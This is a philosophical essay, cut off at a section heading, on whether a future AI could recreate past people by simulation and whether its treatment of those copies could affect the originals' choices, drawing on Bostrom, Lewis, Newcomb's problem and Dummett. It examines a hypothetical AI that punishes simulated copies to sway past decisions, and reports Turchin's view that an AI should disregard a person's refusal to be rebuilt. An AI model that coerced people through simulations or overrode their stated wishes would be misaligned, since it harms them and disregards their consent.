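# Could a Future AI Simulate People of the Past, and Could Doing So Affect Their Choices?

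## The two questions and the ideas they need

An ancestor simulation is a computer simulation of earlier people, detailed enough that the simulated people are conscious. Nobody has built one. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known version of the idea in *Are you living in a computer simulation?* (2003). He suggested that later generations with enormous computing power might use some of it to run detailed simulations of their ancestors, or of people like their ancestors.

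Discussions of such simulations tend to treat two questions as one. The first is how closely a future AI could recreate people who lived before it, which depends on computing, neuroscience and how much evidence about them survives. The second is whether anything the AI does to those recreations could make a difference to what the original people chose. This question is about causation and rational choice, so a faster computer would not settle it.

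### The diarist

Suppose a diarist in 2026 must decide whether to publish or burn their private diaries. In 2100, a powerful AI collects whatever evidence survives of the diarist's life and builds a simulated person to match. The AI also finds out what the diarist did with the diaries. It gives the simulated person a good life if the diarist published them and a bad one if the diarist burned them.

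The diarist who lived in 2026 is the original, and the simulated person is the copy. The record is all the physical traces of the diarist that the AI could still collect, including letters, emails, photographs, medical files, whatever other people wrote down, and the diaries if they weren't burned. Burning the diaries shrinks the record, so an AI that punishes the copy for burning them has less to build that copy from.

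The usual starting point for deciding whether one of these events makes a difference to another is a definition that the philosopher David Lewis gave in 1973, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) sets out. An event B depends causally on a distinct event A if B would occur were A to occur, and would not occur were A not to occur. The test is to hold history fixed up to A, change only A, and see whether B changes as the future unfolds from there.

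In the diarist's case, the copy's treatment depends causally on the diarist's choice. If the diarist had decided to burn everything instead of publishing, with all earlier events the same, the copy's life in 2100 would have been bad instead of good. But the choice does not depend causally on the treatment. If the AI relented and was kind to the copy of a diarist who had burned everything, what happened before 2100 would stay the same, including the burning.

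Lewis barred what he called "backtracking" counterfactuals from tests of causation. These revise the past to fit a change in the future, and they make two effects of a common cause look like cause and effect. One example is the claim that, given the AI's rule, if the copy had enjoyed a good life, the diarist would have to have published. This is fine as an inference from evidence, but using it to test causation would give the opposite result. Lewis did not mean to rule out backward causation, in which a later event causes an earlier one. He thought it was conceptually possible, and took it to be a contingent fact about the world that events typically depend on earlier events rather than later ones.

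Even if the AI were powerful enough to make a copy that matches the diarist in every memory and habit, the test would give the same result, because the AI still acts in 2100 and the fire burned in 2026. Better copying does not make the past any more open to influence, since the AI matches the copy to a person who has already decided. So a yes to the question of power does not imply a yes to the question of influence. A yes to the second question requires a further premise, perhaps about which of the two people the diarist is or how two runs of the same reasoning are related.

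Beliefs about the future, however, can affect a choice. If the diarist hears in 2026 that some later AI will reward people who publish, and believes it, that may well change the decision. But the diarist forms that belief in 2026, and it would have the same effect even if nobody ever built the AI.

### Four levels of fidelity

Fidelity is how closely a copy matches its original. "Simulating people of the past" can mean anything from imitating their prose to rerunning their lives, so it helps to separate four levels of fidelity.

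A model of an era's writing is the least demanding, and such models already exist. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, a language model trained on 54 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of historical text, with a knowledge cutoff of 1913. A larger model, Talkie, was trained on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1930 (*Time Machine Experiments*, 2026). Models like these produce text that a certain type of person from the period might have written. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of this ability for the years 1831 to 1930. The researchers imagine a user asking for the voice of "an American fashion writer in the 1870s", not of a named individual. They found no model fully persuasive so far, and they warn that modelling texts may not amount to modelling the minds behind them. At this level,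 the AI of 2100 could write diary entries typical of 2026, but none of them would have to resemble the diarist's.

The next level up is a model of one person's behaviour. It would answer a letter as the diarist would have, by whatever internal means. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) distinguishes this level from the next. In its vocabulary, which is narrower than everyday usage, a simulation mimics outward results, while an emulation mimics the internal causal dynamics that produce them. The paper's formal version treats the person as a system that gives an output at each moment and whose state *x* changes by a rule *f*, so that *x*(*t*+1) = *f*(input, *x*(*t*)). A second system simulates the person if it gives the same outputs for the same inputs, within some tolerance. It emulates the person only if its state changes by the same rule *f*, apart from a relabelling of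 the states. A behavioural model could therefore respond as the diarist would in every conversation and still contain nothing that corresponds to the diarist's deliberating over the fire.

Sandberg and Bostrom call a model of a brain a "mind emulation" if it is detailed and correct enough to produce the experiences of a mind, and a "person emulation" if that mind is a particular person's. How the AI treats the copy starts to matter at this level, because the copy is someone with experiences. This assumes what philosophers call substrate-independence, the idea that a computer would have conscious experiences too if it replicated a brain's computational processes finely enough, say at the level of individual synapses. Bostrom takes this as given but admits that it is not entirely uncontroversial.

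The procedure that Sandberg and Bostrom describe starts with a detailed scan of a particular brain. Unless someone preserved the diarist's brain, the AI of 2100 has only the record to work from. Even an excellent copy of the diarist, back in front of the fireplace, may publish the diary that the original burned. A system of just three neurons can behave chaotically, with tiny initial differences growing into large ones, so an emulation can drift away from its original while staying within the range of what the original might have done.

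An exact replay of history would not allow that, because every decision and accident would turn out as it did the first time. Bostrom considers a simulation of the whole universe down to the quantum level infeasible without radically new physics. Turchin, Batin and colleagues (2019), in *Simulation Typology and Termination Risks*, likewise hold that quantum uncertainty and complexity would keep even the most advanced simulation from predicting the real world.

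Ancestor simulations, as Bostrom describes them, need less than this. The simulators only have to supply enough detail that the people inside notice nothing odd. They can leave out the microscopic structure of the Earth's interior, and fill in what an electron microscope shows when somebody looks through one. That makes a simulation realistic, but not necessarily faithful to the past. A simulated 2026 could convince everyone in it without containing anyone who ever lived.

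### Bostrom's three alternatives

Bostrom's 2003 paper is the source of most later discussion, and readers often take it to prove more than it does. Its core is a piece of counting. Let *P* be the fraction of human-level civilisations that survive to a "posthuman" stage, at which they have most of the technology that physics allows. Let *I* be the fraction of those that want to run ancestor simulations and have the means, and *N* the average number that each interested civilisation runs. If a simulated history holds about as many people as a real one, then for every real history there are *P* × *I* × *N* simulated ones, and the share of all people with human-type experiences who live in simulations is

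*P* × *I* × *N* / (*P* × *I* × *N* + 1).

The argument depends on the size of *N*, which Bostrom argues would be huge. He estimated that simulating the entire mental history of humankind would take 10³³ to 10³⁶ operations, and that a computer with the mass of a large planet could perform 10⁴² operations per second. (His own inputs multiply out to about ten times the first figure, but this error doesn't affect the argument.) If *N* is that large, the simulated share can be close to 1 even when *P* and *I* are small. For example, if one civilisation in a thousand reaches the posthuman stage, one in a thousand of those is interested, and each interested one runs a billion simulations, the product of *P*, *I* and *N* is 1,000 and the simulated share is 1,000/1,001, or 99.9%.

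The only ways to avoid a share near 1 are to make *P* or *I* almost zero. Hence the three alternatives, of which Bostrom concludes that at least one is true:

1. Almost no civilisations at our level reach a posthuman stage.
2. Almost no posthuman civilisations are interested in running ancestor simulations.
3. Almost all people with our kind of experiences live in simulations.

He does not say which. Bostrom (2025) later points out in *The Simulation Argument FAQ* that one can accept the argument and still reject the claim that we are simulated.

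The argument concerns whether we are simulated, not whether simulating people changes the past. *P*, *I* and *N* count civilisations and simulations, and the result is the same however the simulators treat the people they create. The argument does not require much fidelity either, since people who merely resemble the simulators' ancestors count towards the total as much as exact copies do. Someone could accept the argument and still doubt whether an AI in 2100 could recreate a particular diarist.

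### Newcomb's problem

The central puzzle for the question of influence is older and involves no simulations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* recounts that the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969 and named it after the physicist William Newcomb, who devised it. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The chooser may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). Before the choice, a reliable predictor put the million in the opaque box if it predicted one-boxing, or left the box empty if it predicted two-boxing, and then went away.

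| | Predictor foresaw one-boxing | Predictor foresaw two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) consider a version of the problem in which the predictor is right 99% of the time. Two standard rules of choice then lead to opposite choices.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the rule that one should choose the act that would be the best news about how things will go. A follower of EDT takes one box, because learning that one has done so is very good news, since the million is then 99% likely to be there. One-boxing is therefore worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Two-boxing leaves a 1% chance that the predictor erred and the million is there anyway, so it is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000.

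Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule that one should choose the act with the best expected effects. Taking a box doesn't change what is already inside it, so the chooser uses the same credence *p* (a degree of belief between 0 and 1) that the opaque box is full when evaluating either act. One-boxing is worth *p* × $1,000,000. Two-boxing is worth *p* × $1,001,000 + (1 − *p*) × $1,000, which equals *p* × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Two-boxing is $1,000 better whatever *p* is, so a follower of CDT takes both boxes.

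Defenders of one-boxing point out that people who take one box nearly always leave with the million. Causal decision theorists answer that the predictor has arranged to reward an irrational act, and that each of those people would have left with $1,000 more by taking both boxes. The dispute doesn't require an especially good predictor, since with these sums EDT favours one-boxing whenever the accuracy exceeds 50.05%. So even a rough simulation of someone can make the two theories recommend different acts, if its choices match that person's slightly more often than chance.

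In the diarist's case, the AI of 2100 is the chooser and the diarist is the predictor. The diarist has already filled the box by publishing the diaries or left it empty by burning them, based on a guess about how the AI would treat the copy. Rewarding the copy uses some of the AI's resources, much as one-boxing gives up the sure $1,000. Under CDT, the AI might as well keep those resources, because the diaries have already been published or burned. An AI that followed EDT and had not yet looked at the record could treat its own generosity as evidence that the diarist published. The analogy is loose, because a diarist in 2026 has little basis for predicting what a machine will do in 2100, and the machine can check the record before it acts, which is like seeing inside the opaque box before choosing.

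### Four views

Four views cover most positions on these questions. Some are compatible, since someone can hold one view about whether a future AI could simulate people of the past and another about whether doing so could affect their choices.

- A future AI could rebuild past people, working from the record to a copy that has the diarist's own mind, or something close to it.
- Nothing done later can reach a past choice, so whatever the AI does to the copy in 2100, the diarist's decision in 2026 stays as it was.
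- You may yourself be the simulated person: a diarist who cannot tell original from copy from the inside (a case of self-locating uncertainty, or not knowing which person in a known world one is) may have reason to choose as someone whom the AI is about to reward or punish.
- A choice and its simulation vary together, because original and copy run the same decision procedure and the diarist, in deciding, settles what both of them do, an idea that functional decision theory (FDT) turns into a rule of choice.

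## The view that past people can be rebuilt

People hoped to raise the dead by technical means before computers existed. The nineteenth-century Russian thinker Nikolai Fedorov held that the living have a duty to bring back all their forefathers, and that science would one day make this possible. He suggested collecting the atoms of the dead, as Turchin and Chernyakov recount in *Classification of Technological Approaches to the Revival of the Dead*.

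Those who hold the view today want the information instead. They take a person to be a pattern that a computer could run, so it doesn't matter where the atoms have gone if someone can recover the pattern. (Whether the result would be the same person or only someone just like them is a separate dispute.)

The physicist Frank Tipler proposed a way to rebuild past people without any surviving evidence about them. In his account, a superintelligence at the end of time uses the energy of a collapsing universe to simulate every possible human being, including everyone who ever lived. This requires our universe to end in collapse, but astronomers have found since the late 1990s that its expansion is speeding up.

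The philosopher David Chalmers considered a more modest version in 2010. A superintelligent AI would work backwards from a person's records, such as brain scans, genetic material, recordings, writings and what other people said about them, to a system with the same organisation as the person's brain. Chalmers thought that even limited records might be very useful, because human brains have so much structure in common. He was less sure that our successors would want to reconstruct everybody. His own strategy was to write about the subject, in the hope that they would rebuild him "if only to prove me wrong".

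### The procedure

Chalmers did not say how the AI would reconstruct the brain from the records. The fullest answers are in Cannell's *Resurrection through simulation* (2012), a post on the web forum LessWrong, and in Turchin's *You Only Live Twice*, which develops the same idea.

Turchin first mentions some methods that would take fewer resources. An AI could adjust a general model of a human mind until it behaves like the dead person, or it could read someone's posts in order and learn to predict the next one. He expects the first method to produce something like a very advanced chatbot. The second needs a great deal of data. When much of the data is missing, he prefers to simulate the person's whole life from the beginning.

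The first step is to collect every trace of the person. Turchin lists all written sources and video, any brain scans, and DNA that molecule-sized machines might recover from graves, old furniture, paper or even soil. Cannell would rely mainly on the internet and the scanned brains of people who lived late enough to be scanned. Those people might include the diarist's younger friends, whose memories of the diarist would then be added to the record.

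Next the AI picks a starting point and runs history forward. It starts with some known conditions, such as the diarist's DNA and where they grew up, and has to guess the rest. The simulation must also reproduce many known events. Turchin's example is Homer writing the *Iliad*. He adds that the AI could instead run the simulation backwards from known outcomes.

Then it compares the run with the record. The online essay *Resurrection is merely a technical challenge* describes this step for a single life. If the simulated person picks the wrong college, the AI adjusts some parameters and tries again. The essay suggests social media posts as the benchmark, since they are dated and show what someone was thinking. A copy that wrote the same post, word for word and at the same moment, would be strong evidence of success. The essay adds that the AI must avoid overfitting, which means matching the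 known data so closely that the model gets everything else wrong. One could guard against this as statisticians do, by fitting the copy to half of the diarist's emails and checking whether it writes the other half.

The AI discards or corrects any run that contradicts the surviving evidence, and repeats the process until no contradictions remain. For example, if the record shows that a diarist burned their diaries, the AI keeps only the runs in which the copy burns them too, although an emulation left to itself might well have published them. The copy therefore makes the same choice as the original, whether or not the AI has got the diarist's reasons right.

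Cannell argues that chaos need not prevent an AI from simulating a past life. Nobody can forecast the weather more than a few weeks ahead, let alone a human life, but he says the AI already knows a good deal about how things turned out and only has to find a likely path between the known points. On his account, errors need not accumulate. If someone's brain is stored at death and scanned later, the simulation has exact information about that person at that moment and can converge on it.

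This answers the objection for public events. It is a weaker answer for anything that left no trace, because a simulation can match every known fact and still be wrong about what happened in between. Cannell accepts this but doesn't think success has to be complete. Cannell argues that if bringing back a particular historical person is better than inventing someone, then bringing back a roughly similar person is also better than inventing someone, "and the closer the better".

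The AI fills in the remaining unknown details at random. Almost no trace remains of many people from the distant past. Turchin would either include them as hollow figures, like the background characters in a video game, or generate them at random. The randomly generated people would still belong to a tribe, speak its language and hunt mammoths, so they would be fairly typical of their time, though probably not the people who actually lived.

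When a simulated person dies, the AI saves the state of their mind and moves it to a second simulation. This simulation may at first resemble the afterlife the person's religion promised, and the AI gradually explains where they really are.

Rerunning history would also repeat its suffering. Turchin wants the AI to skip moments of unbearable pain and put in only their effects on the mind, but he recognizes that an AI able to work out those effects without running the experience would hardly need the simulation. As a compromise, he would give up some accuracy. For example, if someone lay awake all night with toothache before deciding whether to pay for an implant, and no document records the decision, the AI could pick one at random instead of simulating the night to find out. Cannell is less troubled, arguing that very few people would rather not have existed and that a joyful afterlife could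 outweigh a finite amount of pain.

*Very accurate ancestor simulation*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes a method that involves no guessing. Machines would cool the Earth, take it apart layer by layer, measure its particles and compute their past states by running physics in reverse. The essay estimates that a quantum computer with about a third of Jupiter's mass could hold the simulation, and it allows billions of years for the job. It bases the plan on the second law of thermodynamics, which it mistakenly takes to forbid the destruction of information. The second law is that entropy doesn't decrease. The plan actually depends on the basic laws of physics being reversible, and it needs information about nearly all the particles involved. Cannell considers full reversal and calls the requirements "ridiculously impractical", because the AI would need the state of every atom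 on Earth and every photon that has left it. The light that escaped from the diarist's fire, for example, will be 74 light years away by 2100.

### What it would cost

Defenders of the view usually take their figures for computing power from Bostrom. Each of his estimates depends on an assumption.

| What Bostrom estimates | Figure | What the figure assumes |
|---|---|---|
| One brain, judged from the retina | 10¹⁴ operations per second | The rest of the brain costs about as much to imitate, for its size, as the retinal circuits that sharpen contrast |
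| One brain, judged from its synapses | 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁷ operations per second | Counting synapses and how often they fire is enough, without modelling their inner workings |
| All human mental history | 10³³ to 10³⁶ operations in total | Brains account for nearly all the cost, and the program fills in the surroundings only as people notice them |
| A computer with the mass of a large planet | 10⁴² operations per second | Engineers can build nanotechnology that so far exists as designs, with no new physics |

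On these figures, the planet-sized computer could simulate every human life in a millionth of a second. Bostrom's estimate could be off by several orders of magnitude and the simulation would still be feasible. Turchin thinks that even a physical rerun of history, with biological people on a staged Earth as in the film *The Truman Show*, would take no more than the resources of one solar system.

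But Bostrom estimated the computing needed for a single run of a history that only has to convince the people in it. Cannell and Turchin's procedure searches for one particular history, which takes far more. At a million full runs per second, the planet-sized computer would get through about 3 × 10¹³ runs in a year. If it tried every combination of unknown facts, it could settle about 45 independent yes-or-no questions in that time. Each further question doubles the number of combinations, so a million such computers could settle only about 65, and a single life contains many more unknowns than that.

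Feasibility therefore depends on being able to correct one part of a run, such as the diarist's schooldays, without restarting the whole simulation. Cannell says that constrained simulation converges much faster than brute force, but gives no figure. If each unknown could be solved separately, the computation needed would grow in proportion to the number of unknowns, and Bostrom's margin might well be enough. But people's lives affect one another, and nobody has shown how far they can be reconstructed separately.

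People who hold this view see the entanglement as an advantage. Turchin argues that rebuilding everyone together takes less work per person. To simulate the diarist's life, the AI has to simulate at least parts of the lives of hundreds or thousands of people the diarist met, and most of that work is wasted if it is rebuilding only the diarist. A single piece of evidence can also help rebuild many people who shared a world. If the AI learns that a town had a tower, it learns something about what every inhabitant saw each day, and that somebody built the tower. A letter from the diarist to a cousin is evidence about both of them.

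Cannell has made the related argument that most of the extra resources needed for an accurate history go into research and setup, which the AI does only once. Let *F* be the resources used for this one-time work, *c* the resources used to run one mind, and *n* the number of people. The total per person is then *F*/*n* + *c*, which falls towards *c* as *n* grows. Each person's share of *F* is tiny if the AI simulates a hundred billion people, roughly the number who have ever lived, whereas simulating a single diarist takes all of *F*.

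This is a good argument that anyone who means to rebuild one person should consider rebuilding many. It doesn't make the project easy, since the total work still rises with each person added. It also assumes that the work of matching the historical record stays the same however many people are rebuilt, but each new person has private details that can't be determined from towers or letters.

### Making every possible person

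Some people who hold this view would rather avoid the search. If the AI can't tell which of many possible diarists was the real one, it could create them all, and the real one would be among them. Turchin points out that the number of possible humans is finite, since a body contains only so many atoms and they can combine in only so many ways. Many of those combinations would also differ too little to matter. Even so, he doesn't think a single universe has the resources to make them all.

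A limited form of the idea may be more feasible. *Righting past wrongs by recovering past lives via simulation*, another post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes making many plausible copies of each person, consistent with the record, so that at least one comes very close. The post suggests that between a thousand and a million copies might be enough for someone with a large digital footprint, but says that the number is completely made up. The attempt would succeed if the dead person would have recognised themselves in one of the copies.

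In 2006 the writer Paul Almond suggested a way to make every possible mind with very little computing. In his thought experiment, as Turchin relates it, a technician loses someone's brain scan and writes a program that fills an empty file with ones and zeros, taking each digit from a random quantum event. According to the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible outcome of such an event happens in some branch of reality. If that is right, the new file will exactly match the lost scan in some branch.

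Turchin sees several problems with this. The branch that contains the right mind is a vanishingly small part of the whole. If a mind takes up 10¹⁵ bytes, as he supposes, the chance of producing it at random is one in 2 raised to the power of 8 × 10¹⁵. He calls the share of reality in which a given person exists their "measure", and some writers hold that a drop of this size is as bad as death. In nearly all the other branches, the program produces garbage. When it does produce a mind, that mind will usually be damaged, or its memories won't fit its personality. In real people the two fit because their traits come from the lives they have led.

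He offers four repairs and explains them with a toy example. Bob wants to bring back his dead friend John Smith, and only John's name matters. If Bob generates random characters, he almost always gets gibberish, and the real John appears in fewer than one branch in 10³⁰.

The first repair is to start from a general model of the human mind, so that Bob draws from actual human names. He now gets someone like "Maria Stuart", and John's chances improve to one in 10¹⁰. This requires a model in which almost any random setting produces a workable human being, and Turchin assumes that a future AI will find such a model.

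The second method uses whatever evidence survives. Bob remembers that the surname was either Smith or Simpson, so he tosses a quantum coin to choose between them, and John's share rises to a half. This assumes that the record has already narrowed the candidates to a manageable number. Bob will be content with either result because both fit everything he remembers, but John would be content only with Smith.

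Turchin brings in parallel worlds to address John's interests. Suppose another world is exactly like Bob's, except that the dead friend really was called Simpson. The Bob in that world has the same memories and makes the same coin toss. In each world, half the branches produce a Smith and half a Simpson. Across both worlds, Smith's share is ½ + ½ = 1, and so is Simpson's. Neither man has lost anything, though each may come back in a world where he never lived.

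This third repair requires more assumptions than the others. The other worlds have to exist, though Turchin allows that another kind of multiverse would work as well as the quantum one. The Bobs in those worlds have to run the experiment rather than leave it to the other Bobs. A Smith created in another world has to count as the Smith who died in this one. The coin's odds also have to match how common each name is across the worlds. If the friend was really called Smith in nine such worlds out of ten, a fair coin would produce too small a share of Smiths, and the Bobs would have to give that name a nine-in-ten chance. To do this, they would need to know how common each kind of friend is across the worlds, which is the sort of information the record lacks.

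The fourth repair randomizes events in the person's life instead of features of the finished mind. Say the record shows that the diarist burned the diaries but not why. Rather than pick a motive at random, the AI would randomly choose how some unrecorded earlier event turned out, perhaps a quarrel with a friend, and then simulate what followed, so that the motive fits the memories. This assumes that the AI can simulate a whole life at least once. A diarist whose earlier event went the other way would be rebuilt only in other branches, so the diarist's own return still depends on parallel worlds.

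If there are no such worlds, Bob gets a friend who matches what he remembers, but John has probably not come back. Turchin accepts this and advises people to keep preserving data about themselves in case the rest of the scheme fails. Turchin and Chernyakov consider cryonics, the freezing of bodies or brains after death, the method most likely to work because it rests on the fewest assumptions. They rank reconstruction from traces second and regard all other methods as more hypothetical.

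### Why anyone would do it

Turchin and Chernyakov also say the project requires our descendants to take an interest in it. Cannell expects they will, out of love. People tend to value themselves most, then their family, then people they have known, then strangers who resemble them. He argues that if they gain the power to create people, they will use it in roughly that order, bringing back a lost parent before inventing someone new.

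A commenter under his post extends this into a chain in which the first people who can revive others bring back those they lost most recently, who then want their own dead back, and so on through the generations. Another commenter notes that each link relies on the memories of people who are themselves reconstructions, so grandparents would come out less accurate than parents, and nobody would be able to tell. The discussion also contains a hint of self-interest, since people who rescue the dead can more reasonably expect to be rescued later themselves.

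Historical study might also rebuild people of the past without anyone intending it. Cannon (2010), in *Resurrection is the Natural Consequence of Genealogy*, imagines one historian sketching a person from the past, a second improving the sketch, and others continuing without end. Historians have been doing the first two steps for thousands of years. Cannon suggests that if the process could continue indefinitely, the portrait would eventually become so detailed that the person would be alive again. The argument depends on there always being more to find out.

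Another motive is justice. *Righting past wrongs* starts from the intuition that anyone whose life was full of suffering, or cut short by murder or disease, deserves a second chance. Its author likes the idea but doesn't think it is worth pursuing now, because reducing the risk of human extinction seems far more urgent.

Whatever its motive for rebuilding the dead, an AI could instead use the resources to create new people who are happy from the start, which would avoid the suffering that a rerun of history involves. Turchin answers that we don't reason this way about the living, since society looks after the terminally ill even though bringing new healthy children into the world would cost less. People have bonds with particular others, and he connects Fedorov's duty to these bonds. Anyone the AI revives will have parents of their own to miss, so the duty eventually extends to everyone who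 has ever lived. The comparison with the terminally ill is weaker than it looks, because a patient already exists, whereas the AI has to decide whether to make the copy at all.

Some people would not want to be rebuilt. The diarist may have burned the diaries to prevent it. Turchin would let people refuse, and would replace them with figures that have no inner life wherever they appear in other people's lives. But he argues that refusing can backfire. If kind AIs respect the refusal and cruel ones ignore it, only cruel AIs will have copies of the diarist. He concludes that a kind AI should probably not take such a wish literally, which would leave the diarist with no way to refuse kind AIs or cruel ones.

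An AI would have these human motives only if its makers gave them to it or if it served people who felt them. Even then, they would give it little reason to treat the copy as the AI of 2100 does in the diarist's case. Someone who revives the dead out of love or a sense of justice would want the diarist to have a good life whether or not the diaries survived, and a historian would want the copy's life to match the original. *Very accurate ancestor simulation* rejects endless punishment even for Hitler, and would have the AI give him a conscience and release him once he truly regretted what he did. An AI that made the copy suffer because the diaries were burnt would need a different motive, such as a wish to have influenced the diarist's choice.

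## The view that nothing done later can reach a past choice

On the causal view, an AI that punished the copy to influence the diarist's choice would be wasting its effort. By 2100, the diaries will have been published or burned decades earlier. The AI can make the copy's life good or bad, or stop the simulation halfway through, but it can't change what the diarist chose.

Lewis's test of causal dependence also gives the answer no. The test holds history fixed up to the supposed cause, so any earlier effect stays in place automatically, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Backward Causation* (2001) points out. The test would therefore give the same answer even in a world where later events did bring about earlier ones, so the causal view needs other support.

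A fairer test uses a definition of causation that doesn't mention time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Retrocausality in Quantum Mechanics* (2019) uses the interventionist account, in which A causes B if and only if manipulating A is an effective way to manipulate B. The question is then whether anyone in 2100 could control what the diarist did by treating the copy one way or another.

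Backward causation doesn't require anyone to change the past, just as ordinary causation doesn't require anyone to change the future. If the diarist is going to publish, no one can make it true that the diarist both will and won't. People help to make the future what it will be, and a backward cause would help to make the past what it was in the same way. If an AI had this power, the diarist would have published all along, partly because of how the AI was going to behave, and there would be no burned diary to restore. This requires the events of 2100 to be as real as those of 2026, because an event that doesn't exist can't cause anything. Philosophers call this view of time eternalism. It allows backward causation but gives no reason to think that it happens.

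### Preventing the cause after the effect

In 1956, the philosopher Max Black tried to show that backward causation is impossible. He imagined Houdini announcing how a penny will land, one minute before somebody tosses it. Houdini is always right. His announcements don't affect the tosses, nothing earlier causes the announcements, and the announcement and the toss have no common cause. The toss then seems to cause the announcement.

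Black replied that once Houdini has spoken, we can decide not to toss the coin, and the announcement will have occurred without its supposed cause. We could also learn to toss the coin so that it lands the other way. If this works, Houdini is no longer always right. If it never works, his announcement must be affecting the toss, which would be extraordinary, but the cause would still come before the effect. This became known as the bilking argument. In the diarist's case, someone in 2100 could read the published diaries and then make the copy miserable anyway.

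Garrett (2022), in *Max Black and Backwards Causation*, thinks that Black failed to show that backward causation is impossible. People might be able to toss the coin so that it contradicts Houdini's announcement but never do so, in which case he would still always be right. If somebody does prevent a toss, the announcement may have a different cause, just as a light that is usually on because of one switch can be on because of another. Garrett suggests that preventing the toss could itself cause the earlier announcement. He admits that this kind of causation is very contrived, since forgetfulness or a lightning strike that prevented the toss would also have to be able to cause the announcement, but he sees nothing impossible in it.

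Even if Garrett is right, his proposal is no use to the AI. Suppose that either kindness or cruelty to the copy would have caused the diarist to publish. Then the diarist publishes whichever the AI chooses, so the AI has no control over that decision.

The diarist's case also differs from Black's in a more basic way, because there is an ordinary connection between the diarist's choice and the copy's life. Black had to stipulate that Houdini's announcements and the tosses have no such connection, because otherwise nobody would think of a backward one. In the diarist's case, the AI finds out what the diarist did and treats the copy accordingly. That fully explains why the copies of people who published have good lives, so there is nothing left for a backward cause to explain.

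### The dancing chief

In *Bringing About the Past*, Dummett (1964) argues that trying to affect the past need not be absurd. He begins with a father who hears that a ship sank two hours ago, leaving a few survivors, and prays that his son was among them. The obvious objection is that the son has either drowned or not, so the prayer is either useless or superfluous.

Dummett noticed that this has the same form as an argument popular in London during the bombing. People reasoned that either a bomb was going to kill them or it wasn't, so going to the shelter was either useless or unnecessary. Hardly anyone accepts this argument, since going to the shelter may be what saves you. Anyone who rejects it therefore needs a further reason to accept the argument about the ship.

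Dummett imagines a tribe whose young men go on a lion hunt to prove their courage. They travel for two days, hunt for two and spend two coming home. The chief dances for all six days to make them brave, though the hunt is over after the fourth. When visitors tell him that the last two days of dancing are pointless, he replies that an earlier chief danced for only four days, with disastrous results, and that the young men also behaved badly on two occasions when he himself fell ill after the fourth day.

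The visitors propose an experiment in which the chief dances after observers return and report that the young men were cowards. If he manages to dance, dancing doesn't guarantee bravery. If he can't move his legs, it looks as though the cowardice is preventing the dance, and he was never free to dance as he chose. But Dummett describes a series of results that wouldn't shake the chief's confidence. Now and then he dances and the men really were cowards, so he concludes that the dance didn't work that time. Once a snake bites him and he can't dance. Quite often he dances and it later emerges that the observers were lying. After enough of these results, he would start to treat his own dancing as a reason to doubt a bad report.

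By then the chief has given up a belief that most people never question. Dummett concludes that nobody can consistently hold all three of the following about a present action and a past event:

1. The action makes it more likely that the event happened.
2. The agent is free to perform the action or not.
3. The agent can find out whether the event happened, whatever they intend to do.

We don't hold the third belief about many future events, because our intentions are part of our evidence about them. Dummett thinks affecting the past seems impossible because we do hold this belief about the past. He knew of no argument that would dissuade someone who preferred to give it up.

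The AI can find evidence of whether the diarist published the diaries or burned them, such as a library catalogue entry or a neighbour's email about the smell of burning paper. This evidence is equally good whether the AI then plans to be kind or cruel to the copy, so the AI has no reason to discount it. The AI is also free to treat the copy as it likes. It therefore has to drop the idea that kindness now makes it more likely that the diarist published.

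If the record doesn't show what happened to the diaries, the AI is more like the chief on the fifth day, and it could run an experiment. Suppose it has copies of a thousand diarists and a sealed archive that shows what each original did. It tosses a coin for each copy, treats the copy well on heads and badly on tails, and then opens the archive. If the treatment affected the originals' choices, the originals of well-treated copies would have published more often than the originals of badly treated ones. In the story, the chief expected a result like that because of years of experience, which the AI lacks.

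Garrett (2016), in *Dummett on Bringing About the Past*, agrees that the idea of bringing about the past makes sense but sees no need to restrict what the agent knows. If Garrett is right, the AI's knowledge of the record isn't an obstacle in principle. The AI would still need some way to affect 2026, and the only serious candidates come from physics.

### Loops in time

Some solutions to the equations of general relativity contain closed timelike curves, paths along which an object can return to its own past without ever exceeding the speed of light. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Time Travel and Modern Physics* describes the geometries of these solutions as unlike anything astrophysicists have observed, and Stephen Hawking conjectured that further laws of physics prevent such curves.

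Even if time machines exist, no one could use them to change the past. In the encyclopedia's example, a camera photographs the object that comes out of a time machine, and that object is the developed negative of the same photograph. A dark object gives a light negative and a light object gives a dark one, so neither can be its own negative. Some shade of grey can, if the shade of the negative depends continuously on the shade of the object, because a continuous function *f* from the interval [0, 1] to itself always has a point where *f*(*x*) = *x*. Some systems have no such point, so this doesn't resolve every paradox. Likewise, if a messenger from 2100 knocked on the diarist's door, the visit was part of 2026 from the start, and the choice that the AI reads about in the record already reflects it.

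The messenger might not remember the message anyway. Memories form and people age as entropy, a measure of disorder, increases. Rovelli (2019), in *Can we travel to the past?*, argues that entropy can't keep increasing around a closed loop, because it has to return to its starting value. Gavassino (2024), in *Life on a closed timelike curve*, derives a more detailed result for a spaceship circling in a rotating universe. If *H* is the ship's energy operator and *T* is the time one circuit takes on board, quantum mechanics requires that *e*^(−*iHT*) = 1. Everything inside therefore returns to its original state by the end of the trip, and the passengers lose any memories they formed during it.

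These results apply to paths that close up completely. *Some thermodynamic features in space-times with violation of causality* (2021) criticizes Rovelli for extending his conclusion to paths that merely cross themselves. A traveller on such a path can keep ageing and meet their younger self with their memories intact.

So known physics doesn't quite exclude a messenger who remembers the message. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Time Machines* explains, causation along such a path runs forwards at every point. The messenger would influence the diarist as any visitor would, by arriving in 2026 and talking. The simulation plays no part in this, because an AI with a time machine could send the message without simulating anybody, and running a simulation wouldn't give an AI a time machine.

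### Backward influence without a signal

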